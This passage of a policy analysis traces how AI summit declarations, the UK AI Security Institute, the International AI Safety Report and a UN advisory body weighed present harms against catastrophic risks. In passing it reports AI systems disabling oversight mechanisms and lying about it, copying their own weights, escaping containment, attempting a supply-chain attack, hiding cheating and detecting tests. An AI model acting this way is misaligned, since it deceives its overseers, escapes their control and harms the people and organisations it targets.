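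Britain, which had started the summit series, refused to sign the Paris declaration. It complained that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. The United States, three weeks into President Trump's second term, did not sign either.

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) notes that both returned in New Delhi, the first of these summits in the Global South. The declaration, as published by India's embassy in Belgrade under the title *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". It comes closest to the concerns of Bletchley when the signatories note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This wording closely resembles the 2023 text, in which governments called deepening their understanding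 of "these potential risks" especially urgent.

The declaration covers present harms no better, with nothing on discrimination, fraud, deepfakes or wrongful decisions about benefits. It treats disruption at work as a reason to retrain people, and AI's use of energy and natural resources as a reason to build more efficient systems. Most of the declaration is about spreading access to AI and using it for economic growth. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, for things such as a charter on sharing AI resources and the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools and benchmarks that anyone may use.

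The embassy's copy lists 89 endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), an Indian government-backed reference page, later gave 91. The declaration makes few specific commitments, which is probably why the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom could all endorse it. Their endorsement is therefore weak evidence that they agree on any particular danger.

### What the British institute was meant to study

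Bletchley's most durable result may be an office. During the summit Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it four areas for early testing:

- capabilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, biology or chemistry;
- societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy;
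- how well safeguards and security hold up against attack;
- loss of control, including whether models can deceive their operators or copy themselves.

Discrimination was therefore part of the institute's remit from the start, and ministers repeated this publicly. In a statement recorded by UK Parliament after the summit, they promised that the institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control. The government had put £100 million into the taskforce and pledged to maintain funding at the 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

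In early 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead its research on societal impacts. But its first test results, published that May, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the ability to act as an agent, and the strength of safeguards, not bias. The tests of two models that it later published with its American counterpart also left out bias. The institute did fund outside research on wider risks to society, with grants of up to £200,000 for each of 20 projects, or at most £4 million in total.

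### The renaming of February 2025

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change".

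Both statements can be true only if the institute had hardly worked on bias before. Kyle (2025) came close to saying so ten days later in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, which said that the new name better reflected the priorities the staff had "always" had. That matches the published tests but not the founding remit, which named biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute had published little work on bias, so the minister was mostly withdrawing a promise to do it.

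In a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle wrote that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations". He did not present it as a way to free up money for catastrophic risks. He also wrote that other programmes in the department would deal with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that a system is safe and fit for use. The hosts of Bletchley had made the same kind of argument in 2023, when they left bias to other forums.

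In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had removed from the institute's scope. The AI Now Institute raised a different concern in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025). It saw the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military and national-security uses of frontier AI, uses that it considered dangerous in themselves.

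The renamed institute still covered some present harms. Kyle created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, both of which already have many victims. In effect, the institute dropped its work on discrimination and took on more work against crime. Loss of control also stayed in its remit, and Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

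Birtwistle's question became harder to answer in July 2026, when the prime minister broke up Kyle's old department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* puts the institute in the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, and gives misinformation and online safety to an enlarged culture department. It does not name a department to take over the Fairness Innovation Challenge or the work on AI assurance. Both may well continue, but the "my department" that was said to be handling bias no longer exists.

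### What the institute does now

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its published research agenda covers six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dangerous uses of science, crime, autonomous systems, human influence (AI that manipulates people), and societal resilience (the effects of people and institutions relying widely on AI). The last two are close to what the founding document called societal impacts, but they don't include discrimination.

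The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, published in the summer of 2025, listed its societal resilience team's four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. That December, the institute's *How do AI models persuade* described experiments with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*, that tested how well 19 models could change people's views on over 700 political issues. According to the institute's first trends report, from the same month, over a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The report also described a rise in models' success rate on self-replication tests from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although no model had yet tried to copy itself unprompted.

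The AI Security Institute's blog gives a rough idea of the balance in 2026. It lists 41 posts from the start of the year to 26 October. About five are mainly about effects on society:

- a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity at work;
- a way to measure how far models can help with fraud and cybercrime;
- an analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to find out what people do with agents;
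- research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users;
- a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask.

None of the 41 posts is mainly about discrimination. At least nine are mainly about hacking or defending computers, and many others deal with models that cheat, sabotage work or escape their restrictions. Posts are a poor measure of staff time, because one may announce a partnership and another may report a year's research, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. There is a similar gap in the grants. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 projects under the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. The scheme had £27 million, including its partners' contributions, while the earlier grants on society had at most £4 million.

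Loss of control is also less hypothetical now that some failures have happened, though these were not catastrophes. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its routine cyber tests. A later post examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers it depends on.

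### Whether catastrophic risk lost ground

Catastrophic risk received less attention in the declarations after Seoul, but present harms did not take its place. Present harms had a paragraph in the Bletchley declaration, less detail in Seoul's and almost nothing in New Delhi's, which was mostly about growth, skills and access to technology. This suggests that the two agendas were not simply competing for space, since one should then have gained when the other shrank.

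A more likely explanation is that the later hosts had different goals for the summits. The Week describes India as using the meeting to promote AI's uses in development and social inclusion. Many of the countries that joined after Seoul have no company building frontier models, so access to the technology was probably more pressing for them than how to test it. A longer list of signatories also leaves fewer subjects they can all agree on.

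The institutes answer to fewer governments, and they have kept working on catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that leaders in Seoul agreed to link their institutes. The network still meets, most recently in Seoul in July 2026, but it too has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some of its work covers both present and catastrophic risks. For example, a joint exercise in 2025 tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and how they handle cybersecurity threats.

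In Britain, catastrophic risk was given more weight relative to discrimination, but not relative to every present harm, since fraud and child sexual abuse were given more weight too. There is no sign that the weaker declarations caused this. The promise of long-term funding dates from 2023, when the summit texts still mentioned catastrophe.

Under its founding document, the institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. This is a serious weakness, because its findings matter only if a company or a minister acts on them. At Bletchley and in Seoul, governments at least discussed what they might have to do if tests showed that a model was dangerous. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither tests before release nor the thresholds that ministers had promised to work on, and relies instead on "industry-led voluntary measures".

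## The International AI Safety Report: scope, risk categories and use

The scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley covers present harms and catastrophic risks in much more detail than any summit declaration, and scientists rather than ministers decide its contents. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) was the first version, published in May 2024. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) expanded it the following January, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed it in February 2026. The first two versions had separate headings for bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration. The third dropped all five headings but kept biological weapons and loss of control.

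### Who decides what goes in

Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement of 2023, chairs the project and has "ultimate responsibility" for it. Independent writers draft the chapters and have full discretion over the content. Governments have a say mainly through an advisory panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the UN, the EU and, since the 2025 edition, the OECD. Panel members comment on drafts, but the writers decide which comments to adopt, so a government cannot remove a passage. The writers make no policy recommendations, and the panel does not endorse any policy.

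The number of contributors grew from 75 to 96 and then to more than 100. Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them and civil-society groups to send evidence for the next one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed the 2025 edition. OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026.

The report's senior advisers come from both sides of the 2023 dispute. Geoffrey Hinton signed the extinction statement, Arvind Narayanan co-wrote the reply that questioned its urgency, and Alondra Nelson signed the counter-statement on present harms. All three advised on the 2025 and 2026 editions. The report includes a disclaimer that they do not necessarily agree with every finding, but their involvement makes it hard to dismiss the report as the work of one side.

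The report is not entirely independent of governments, however. Britain's AI Security Institute supplies much of the secretariat, and it dropped bias as a topic a year before the report did. The timing is little evidence of government influence, since the writers had full discretion.

The United States is no longer on the panel. A Commerce Department official sat on it for the first two versions, when 30 countries took part. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an online summary of the full edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), gives the number as 29, and the United States is the only country missing from the new list. American academics still write for the report and advise on it.

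### The space each risk gets

The table below gives a rough count of the pages on each risk, based on the reports' contents pages. Each count runs from the page where the risk's heading starts to the page where the next heading starts. In the interim report, market concentration and the environment together take two pages, shown as one page each.

| Risk | Code | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
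| Fake content and crime | Present | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | Present | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | Shared | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Catastrophic | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Unreliability | Present | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | Present | 2 | 8 | No heading |
| Loss of control | Catastrophic | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Jobs and wages | Other | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Global divide in AI research | Other | 1 | 4 | No heading |
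| Market concentration | Other | 1 | 5 | No heading |
| Environment | Present | 1 | 11 | No heading |
| Privacy | Present | 1 | 5 | No heading |
| Copyright | Present | 2 | 5 | No heading |
| Human autonomy | Present | No heading | No heading | 7 |
| Total | | 22 | 87 | 51 |

Page layouts differ between versions, so shares are easier to compare than page numbers:

| Kind of harm | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
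|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| Catastrophic | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| Shared | 5% | 8% | 14% |
| Other | 23% | 21% | 10% |

The six headings missing from the 2026 edition had covered 38 of the 87 pages on risks in the 2025 edition, or 44%. The longest section in 2025 was on the environment, one page longer than the section on loss of control. Catastrophic risks took up a larger share of the chapter on risks in 2026, even though their coverage fell by four pages, because the rest of the chapter shrank faster.

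Present harms nearly kept their share, mainly because of the new section on human autonomy. It covers people who trust AI output too readily, lose skills they no longer practise, or grow attached to chatbots. In one study, clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided a few months after they began working with AI. The section is hard to code because the International AI Safety Report also uses it for part of what it calls passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand important decisions to machines. If the section is counted as shared, present harms fall to 33% of the pages in 2026, only slightly more than catastrophic risks.

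The kinds of present harm the report covers have also changed. Bias, privacy and pollution can affect people who never use a chatbot, such as a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects. The present harms that remain in the report are mostly criminal uses of AI or harms to its users. Britain's institute made a similar change when it dropped discrimination and took up fraud and emotional dependence. The report and the institute may simply have responded to events, since companion apps now have tens of millions of users.

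All three versions limit their scope to general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and agents. Many of the best-known present harms came from narrower systems, including the risk profiles in the Dutch benefits scandal and the hospital algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients. The interim report sometimes went beyond this scope in its pages on bias, which discussed search engines and the algorithms that health insurers use to allocate care. Even so, a review of general-purpose AI will tend to understate the harm that AI as a whole already does.

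### The reasons for a narrower edition

Bengio and colleagues now concentrate on "emerging risks", which they define as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that a careful review is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including the UN's new scientific panel, can cover AI's broader effects. They acknowledge in a footnote that the 2025 edition also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The footnote does not mention market concentration or the global divide in AI research. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, nevertheless writes in a foreword that the new edition reviews "concentration of power".

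British ministers had defended the agenda at Bletchley in much the same way. This time the other body, the UN panel, published a preliminary report only five months later, and its seven subject areas include human rights, information and democracy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Uncertainty is a less convincing reason for the particular choices. The report continued to cover sexual deepfakes, which are among the best-documented harms from AI, but removed the heading for bias, although much about bias was still unsettled. The 2025 edition described new research showing that language models respond differently to African American English than to Standard American English, and warned that discrimination could be difficult to prove.

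A more likely explanation is that deepfakes become more convincing with each generation of models, while bias has no obvious link to capability. That would fit the definition of emerging risks, which depends on the frontier of AI rather than on a lack of evidence.

The International AI Safety Report still mentions the dropped subjects in passing. It discusses AI's demand for electricity, for example, as a possible limit on training larger models. It mentions copyright when explaining why companies conceal their training data, and biased medical information as an example of unreliability. These mentions do not replace a section of several pages on causes, remedies and gaps in the evidence.

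### Categories based on the cause of harm

All three versions sort risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use means deliberately using AI to hurt others. Malfunctions are failures that no user intended. Systemic risks, such as the loss of many jobs at once, come from the widespread use of AI.

Each category includes both present harms and possible catastrophes. One covers both fraudsters who clone the voice of someone's daughter and terrorists who make pathogens. The section on malfunctions begins with chatbots that invent legal precedents or a discount for bereaved airline passengers. Five pages later, it discusses loss of control, which some experts think could end in human extinction. In the first two versions, bias came between unreliability and loss of control, which made the transition less abrupt.

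There is good reason to discuss unreliable chatbots and loss of control together, since both stem from developers' inability so far to make systems behave reliably as intended, which Brauner and Chan pointed to in 2023. But Bengio and colleagues insist that the two differ, because loss of control would require a system capable enough to defeat people's attempts to stop it. Some remedies therefore help with only one of them. Connecting a chatbot to a database of real court cases makes it less likely to invent one, but would do nothing about a system that was hiding its plans.

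Sorting risks by cause is useful to officials because different people deal with crime, faulty products and unemployment. But officials learn little from it about how bad a harm is or whether it has happened yet. The 2025 edition addressed this in its key findings by separating harms that were "already well established" (scams, sexual deepfakes, bias, unreliability and privacy violations) from risks for which evidence was gradually emerging (large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control). The 2026 summary is organized by the three categories instead, so readers have to work out for themselves which harms have already occurred.

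### Evidence for deepfakes and for loss of control

Nobody disputes that deepfakes cause harm, but it is unclear how common that harm is. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% reported that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. In Britain, 15% of adults said they had seen pornographic deepfakes. Apart from such surveys, the International AI Safety Report relies mostly on databases of reported incidents, which miss many cases because victims are too embarrassed or afraid to report them. The evidence gives a reasonable idea that the victims are mostly women and girls, but it can't support a good estimate of their number.

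The 2026 edition states that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic. The 2025 edition gives the same percentage and attributes it to a 2019 study. That study predates the public release of today's image generators, so the share may now be higher or lower.

The evidence on remedies is more precise. In one experiment, warning labels raised the proportion of people who spotted an AI-generated video from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most viewers still missed it. Spotting a fake also does not always prevent harm, since a sexual image of a child is harmful even if everyone knows that AI generated it.

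The question about loss of control is whether it could happen at all. The interim report relied heavily on theory, including mathematical models that support the argument that a capable agent would tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The report cautioned that much of this research assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers can influence a real system's goals.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report had more experiments to draw on. In one, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In another, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. The report presented these results as demonstrations of ability under artificial conditions. It added that current models failed at some of the steps needed to spread on their own,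 such as passing identity checks to rent computing power.

The International AI Safety Report identifies three conditions that would all have to hold for humans to lose control of an AI system. The system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to a power grid or to cloud computing. Separating these conditions gives researchers distinct things to test and officials something to regulate. A government that doubts the first condition could still restrict AI systems' access to critical infrastructure.

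Experts disagree much more about loss of control than about deepfakes, and the report's description of their disagreement has changed. The interim report described some experts who found loss-of-control scenarios implausible, some who found them likely, and some who considered them "low-likelihood risks" that deserved attention because they were so severe. The 2025 report changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" in describing the third group's view. The 2026 report described only two groups, one that found the scenarios implausible and one that found them likely enough to deserve attention.

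These summaries do not give the share of experts who hold each view, so the same sentences could be used whether 5% or 95% of experts thought loss of control implausible. A reader also cannot tell whether the change from "low" to "modest" reflects new evidence, a different set of experts or an editor's preference. A regular survey with the same questions would be more informative, although the interim report rightly cautions that opinions cannot replace research.

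The International AI Safety Report does not hold present and catastrophic harms to the same standard of evidence. It would be unreasonable to expect this, because requiring documented victims would exclude every catastrophe until after it had happened. However, each section follows nearly the same template, with key information, updates, gaps and challenges for policymakers, which can make the evidence seem more alike than it is. Bengio and colleagues do caution that a risk's inclusion does not mean that it is likely or severe, or that governments should act on it.

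### The evidence dilemma

Since 2025 the International AI Safety Report has organised much of its advice around the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect. A government that acts early may impose rules that prove useless or harmful, but one that waits for clear evidence may have too little time left to act. The interim report had appealed to the precautionary principle, which mostly supports early action. The evidence dilemma is more balanced because it also considers the risks of acting too soon.

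In 2025, for example, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that these would help a novice make a biological weapon. They released the models with extra safeguards, although nobody had shown that the danger was real. The safeguards probably blocked some biologists' legitimate questions, perhaps needlessly, but if the danger was real, the first clear evidence without them might have been an attack. The choice is harder for models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall them after learning that they are dangerous.

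The 2025 edition describes two ways to ease the dilemma. A company or government can decide in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards, so that nobody has to decide in a hurry. Or it can require the developer to show that a model is safe before release, so that missing evidence delays the release rather than the safeguards. Both depend on good tests, and testing has become harder because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well only during tests would pass.

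The dilemma is much less of an obstacle to action on most present harms. The United States outlawed publishing sexual deepfakes in May 2025, without reliable figures on how many there were, because it was clear enough that they hurt people. With discrimination, too, officials more often lack legal powers, money or political support than proof that the problem exists. Effects on jobs are an intermediate case. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on total employment, while others found fewer jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. A government that waited for total employment to change could act too late to help people now starting their careers.

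Bengio and colleagues also use the dilemma to justify the narrower scope of the 2026 edition. They write that it is most acute "where scientific understanding is thinnest", so they concentrate there. This is a sensible way to divide up scientific work, but it means that the better researchers document a harm, the weaker the case for covering it in the report, even if governments have done nothing about it. A minister who read the contents page as a list of priorities would wrongly conclude that discrimination is a low one.

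### An objection from inside the panel

The interim report ends with a page of "differing views", where panel members could record disagreements that remained after seeing a near-final draft. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member, commented there. Seoighe found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. Seoighe also wanted more on AI's effects on education, democracy and information, and called the lack of attention to human-rights assessments a significant omission.

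The first complaint would apply most to the passages on loss of control and other catastrophes, while the second is that harms to people's rights need more coverage. Together, they resemble the distraction argument.

Bengio did not answer Seoighe directly, but he conceded in a closing note that, because of the short timetable, important issues had been left out or covered only briefly. He promised more on the global AI divide and the environment. Coverage of the environment then grew from about one page to eleven, and coverage of the divide from one to four. The 2025 International AI Safety Report also warned against fatalism and stressed that "choices made by people" would determine AI's future, which partly answers the complaint about tone.

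The 2025 edition discusses deepfakes as attacks on a person's honour and reputation, which human-rights law protects against, and has eight pages on bias. The 2026 edition leaves the broader questions of human rights and fairness to other assessments. It also drops the headings for both subjects that Bengio had promised to expand. The 2025 and 2026 contents pages no longer list a section for differing views, so readers cannot see whether any panel member objected.

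### Updates between the editions

A yearly report on AI is partly out of date by the time it appears. The International AI Safety Report 2025 was completed on 5 December 2024, and within weeks OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than earlier ones on several difficult tests. Bengio added a note asking readers to keep this in mind when reading the risk assessments.

To close such gaps, the project began to issue shorter Key Updates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in October 2025 because the field was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication". They reported that the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from 18 minutes to more than two hours within a year. The update mainly covered biological risks, cyberattacks, the oversight of AI systems, and jobs.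 A second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed in November and reviewed technical safeguards and risk management.

The first update already had much of the 2026 edition's narrower focus. It covered areas that had changed a great deal since January, a criterion that favours risks that grow with capability. A harm that continued at the same rate all year would not qualify, however many people it affected.

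Part of the 2026 edition is now out of date too. In February it judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control and could not yet work alone for long periods. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, described AI agents that had recently escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. These episodes meet the report's definition of loss of control only if people cannot regain control, or can do so only at extreme cost. But they were real events rather than laboratory demonstrations, and the February edition had little evidence of that kind.

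Bengio was also speaking for himself. He told the council that it faced an "unprecedented threat" and had to act now, which the report could not do because it is barred from making recommendations. Readers should distinguish the chair's advocacy from the findings of a hundred contributors, some of whom probably disagree with it, though newspapers and ministers may not always do so.

### How governments have used it

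The clearest opportunities for governments to take up the report's findings were the three summits that followed its publication.

Governments received the interim report at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Of its 13 risks, the ministers there singled out weapons and loss of control as potentially severe. They left out bias, which had almost as much space in the report as loss of control. The ministers may have chosen weapons and loss of control independently of the report, because the Bletchley summit had already put both on the agenda.

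The 2025 edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit. The summit's attention to AI's energy demands matched the topic of the edition's longest section, although the French hosts had their own reasons to discuss the environment.

In February 2026 the chair's office announced that the new findings would inform discussions at the summit in New Delhi, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Delegates may have discussed the findings there, but the summit's declaration does not visibly reflect them.

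The ministers introducing each version have also used it for different purposes. In 2024 South Korea's Lee Jong-Ho named concerns on both agendas, from unintended bias to autonomous systems "exceeding human control". Two years later Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, mentioned no particular risk and wrote about trust, adoption and growth. Vaishnaw praised tests for dangerous capabilities but tied safety in the Global South to fair access to computing power and data. That subject is closer to India's summit than to the report's new focus.

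Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the latest edition on a public page, *International AI safety report 2026*. The page gives one example from each risk category: cyberattacks for malicious use, misleading information for malfunctions, and effects on the labour market for systemic risks. For malfunctions, the department chose everyday unreliability over loss of control. Familiar examples make sense on a page for the general public, but someone who read only this summary would get a milder picture of the risks than the report gives.

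The evidence dilemma has spread more widely than any single finding. In its preliminary report in July 2026, the UN panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear, Xinhua reported. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the similarity does not prove that one group influenced the other.

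## The UN advisory body's 2024 report and the mandates that followed

The UN panel that Bengio co-chairs grew out of a proposal by the High-level Advisory Body on AI. António Guterres convened this body for 12 months from 26 October 2023, four days before President Biden signed Order 14110. He chose its 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

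The members came from both sides of the 2023 dispute. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and Alondra Nelson had signed the counter-statement on present harms. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, was a co-chair. The members' terms of reference allowed them to recommend a new international agency for AI, but they decided not to.

### From the interim report to the final one

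The UN AI Advisory Body had only two months to write its first report, *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), as the law professor Kaye (2024) points out in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*. The report therefore proposed principles and functions rather than institutions. It treated the dispute over present and future harms as an open question. The risks it described ranged from biased systems and disinformation to "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI", which the members said might threaten humanity's existence, although people disagreed about how to assess such threats. The members also appealed to the precautionary principle, writing that scientific uncertainty about the risks should not paralyse governments.

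The members consulted more than 2,000 people for the final report, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). The guiding principles stayed the same, as Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) observes, but the treatment of catastrophe changed. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) states that the members focused on near-term opportunities and risks. It mentions extinction as something people raised in the consultations, alongside hopes of boundless prosperity, and states that the members did not know which future was more likely. It discusses loss of control mainly as a possible reason to create an agency later.

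The members also became less ambitious about institutions. In the interim report they had ranked seven functions of international governance by "hardness", from scanning for new risks to enforcing compliance. The final recommendations mostly cover the softer functions. Some people they consulted wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth", but the members reported feedback that monitoring and enforcement would first need treaties.

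### Risks sorted by who is vulnerable

The advisory body called a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and sorted risks by who or what they might harm. The final report reduced the interim report's six groups to four: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. The members hoped that sorting them this way would make policymakers ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable.

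The advisory body's members use children as an example. An official who starts from the risk "loss of privacy" will probably write rules about data, while one who starts from children will also have to consider addictive design, material in languages the children speak, and effects on how they see themselves years later. The members suggest requiring an assessment of how an AI system would affect children, which a list organised by technical failures might never have led to.

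But sorting risks by vulnerability puts present and catastrophic harms in the same entries. One entry, on people's health and safety, lists loneliness and autonomous cars with lethal autonomous weapons and AI's interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems. Another lists border control with terrorism and the escalation of wars. Of the 21 entries, only these two and one on critical infrastructure and financial systems could clearly include a catastrophe. All three also cover smaller harms, so they would count as shared under the coding used for Order 14110. No entry covers only catastrophic risk, and none mentions loss of control.

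Asking who is vulnerable is a reasonable way to decide whom a policy should protect, but a poor way to divide a budget. An engineered pandemic would threaten people in every group, so the question does little to show how much worse the pandemic would be than a biased hiring tool. The question is still useful for catastrophes, because the same pathogen would do more harm in a country with few hospitals, which an analyst who looked only at the global death toll could miss.

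### A survey of 348 experts

The UN technology envoy's office surveyed experts for the advisory body from 13 to 25 May 2024. The 348 respondents came from 68 countries. Half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States. The numbers of men and women were nearly equal. Most of the people the office invited came from its own networks and those of the advisory body, so the results do not necessarily represent AI experts in general.

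The experts rated how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in each of 14 areas over the next 18 months. The scale ran from 1 ("not concerned") to 5 ("very concerned").

| Area | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
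| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% |
| Discrimination | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Unintended actions by autonomous systems | Fewer than half |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems | Fewer than half |

The survey is better evidence about urgency than about importance, because it covered only the 18 months to November 2025. Someone who expected people to lose control of AI in 2035 could honestly have answered "not concerned". So although the results seem to favour present harms, because loss of control was the survey's example of an unintended action by an autonomous system, they support that conclusion only weakly. The item on malicious use does not help to compare present and catastrophic harms, since it covers both ordinary crime and terrorism.

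Experts from outside the Western group were more worried about unintended autonomous actions than those within it, with an average of 3.28 against 2.95. They were more worried in 12 of the 14 areas, but this gap was the second largest, just behind the one for inaccurate information in critical fields such as medicine. Concern about loss of control therefore extended beyond rich Western countries, although both groups ranked it near the bottom.

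Women were more worried than men in every area, especially about human rights violations and discrimination. Discrimination ranked third among women and sixth among men. A mostly male committee might therefore give discrimination a lower priority without anyone intending to.

### Autonomous weapons and the agency that nobody created

The members used their firmest language about autonomous weapons, writing that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI." They wanted states to ban the use of AI to select and attack targets autonomously, and to stop criminals and terrorists from acquiring powerful autonomous systems. At the time, 120 countries supported a new treaty. Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called on states to finish negotiating it by 2026, and the members urged states to meet that deadline.

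Autonomous weapons fall partly under both present and catastrophic harms. The interim report said armies were already using AI systems with some autonomous functions, and the members also feared an arms race that could make wars more likely. Yet none of their seven recommendations deals with such weapons, and they wanted their proposed UN office for AI to focus on civilian uses.

The members gave practical reasons for not recommending an international agency. They thought that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to monitor and enforce, and that governments had little interest in "an expensive new organization". They also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year. The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported that they had held back from recommending a "muscular" world body.

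They still described what such an agency might do, including investigating incidents, checking whether states kept their obligations and coordinating emergency responses. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for power and medicine in return for guarantees that they will not use it for weapons. The members doubted that this bargain would transfer well to AI, because AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, may not be expensive to build or hard to hide. This objection is weaker for the most advanced models, because developers train them on huge computing clusters, which are also expensive and hard to hide. Order 14110 had used the size of such clusters to decide who must report.

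The members suggested three developments that might justify an agency:

- the prospect of systems that people cannot control or contain;
- the use of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which they said current systems did not show.

The members recognised that "waiting for a threat to emerge" could make any response too late, which is one half of the evidence dilemma. They proposed that experts keep watch and that member states make the decision. The AI agents that Bengio described to the Security Council in September 2026 had escaped their containment, so they arguably come close to the first development on the list. But the members did not assign anyone to judge whether that development had occurred, and governments that dislike the idea of an agency can always say that it has not.

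### Unequal access as a third agenda

Much of the final report is about neither present harms nor catastrophes, so its provisions can't all be sorted into those two categories. Suppose a clinic in a poor country has no software for reading scans because nobody has collected suitable medical data there. Its patients lose out, but no AI system has harmed them. The members called such cases "missed uses" and listed the underuse of AI among the risks.

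The access agenda concerns who can use and build AI, and who takes part in decisions about it. To study participation in decisions, the members looked at seven non-UN international initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in the Western group.

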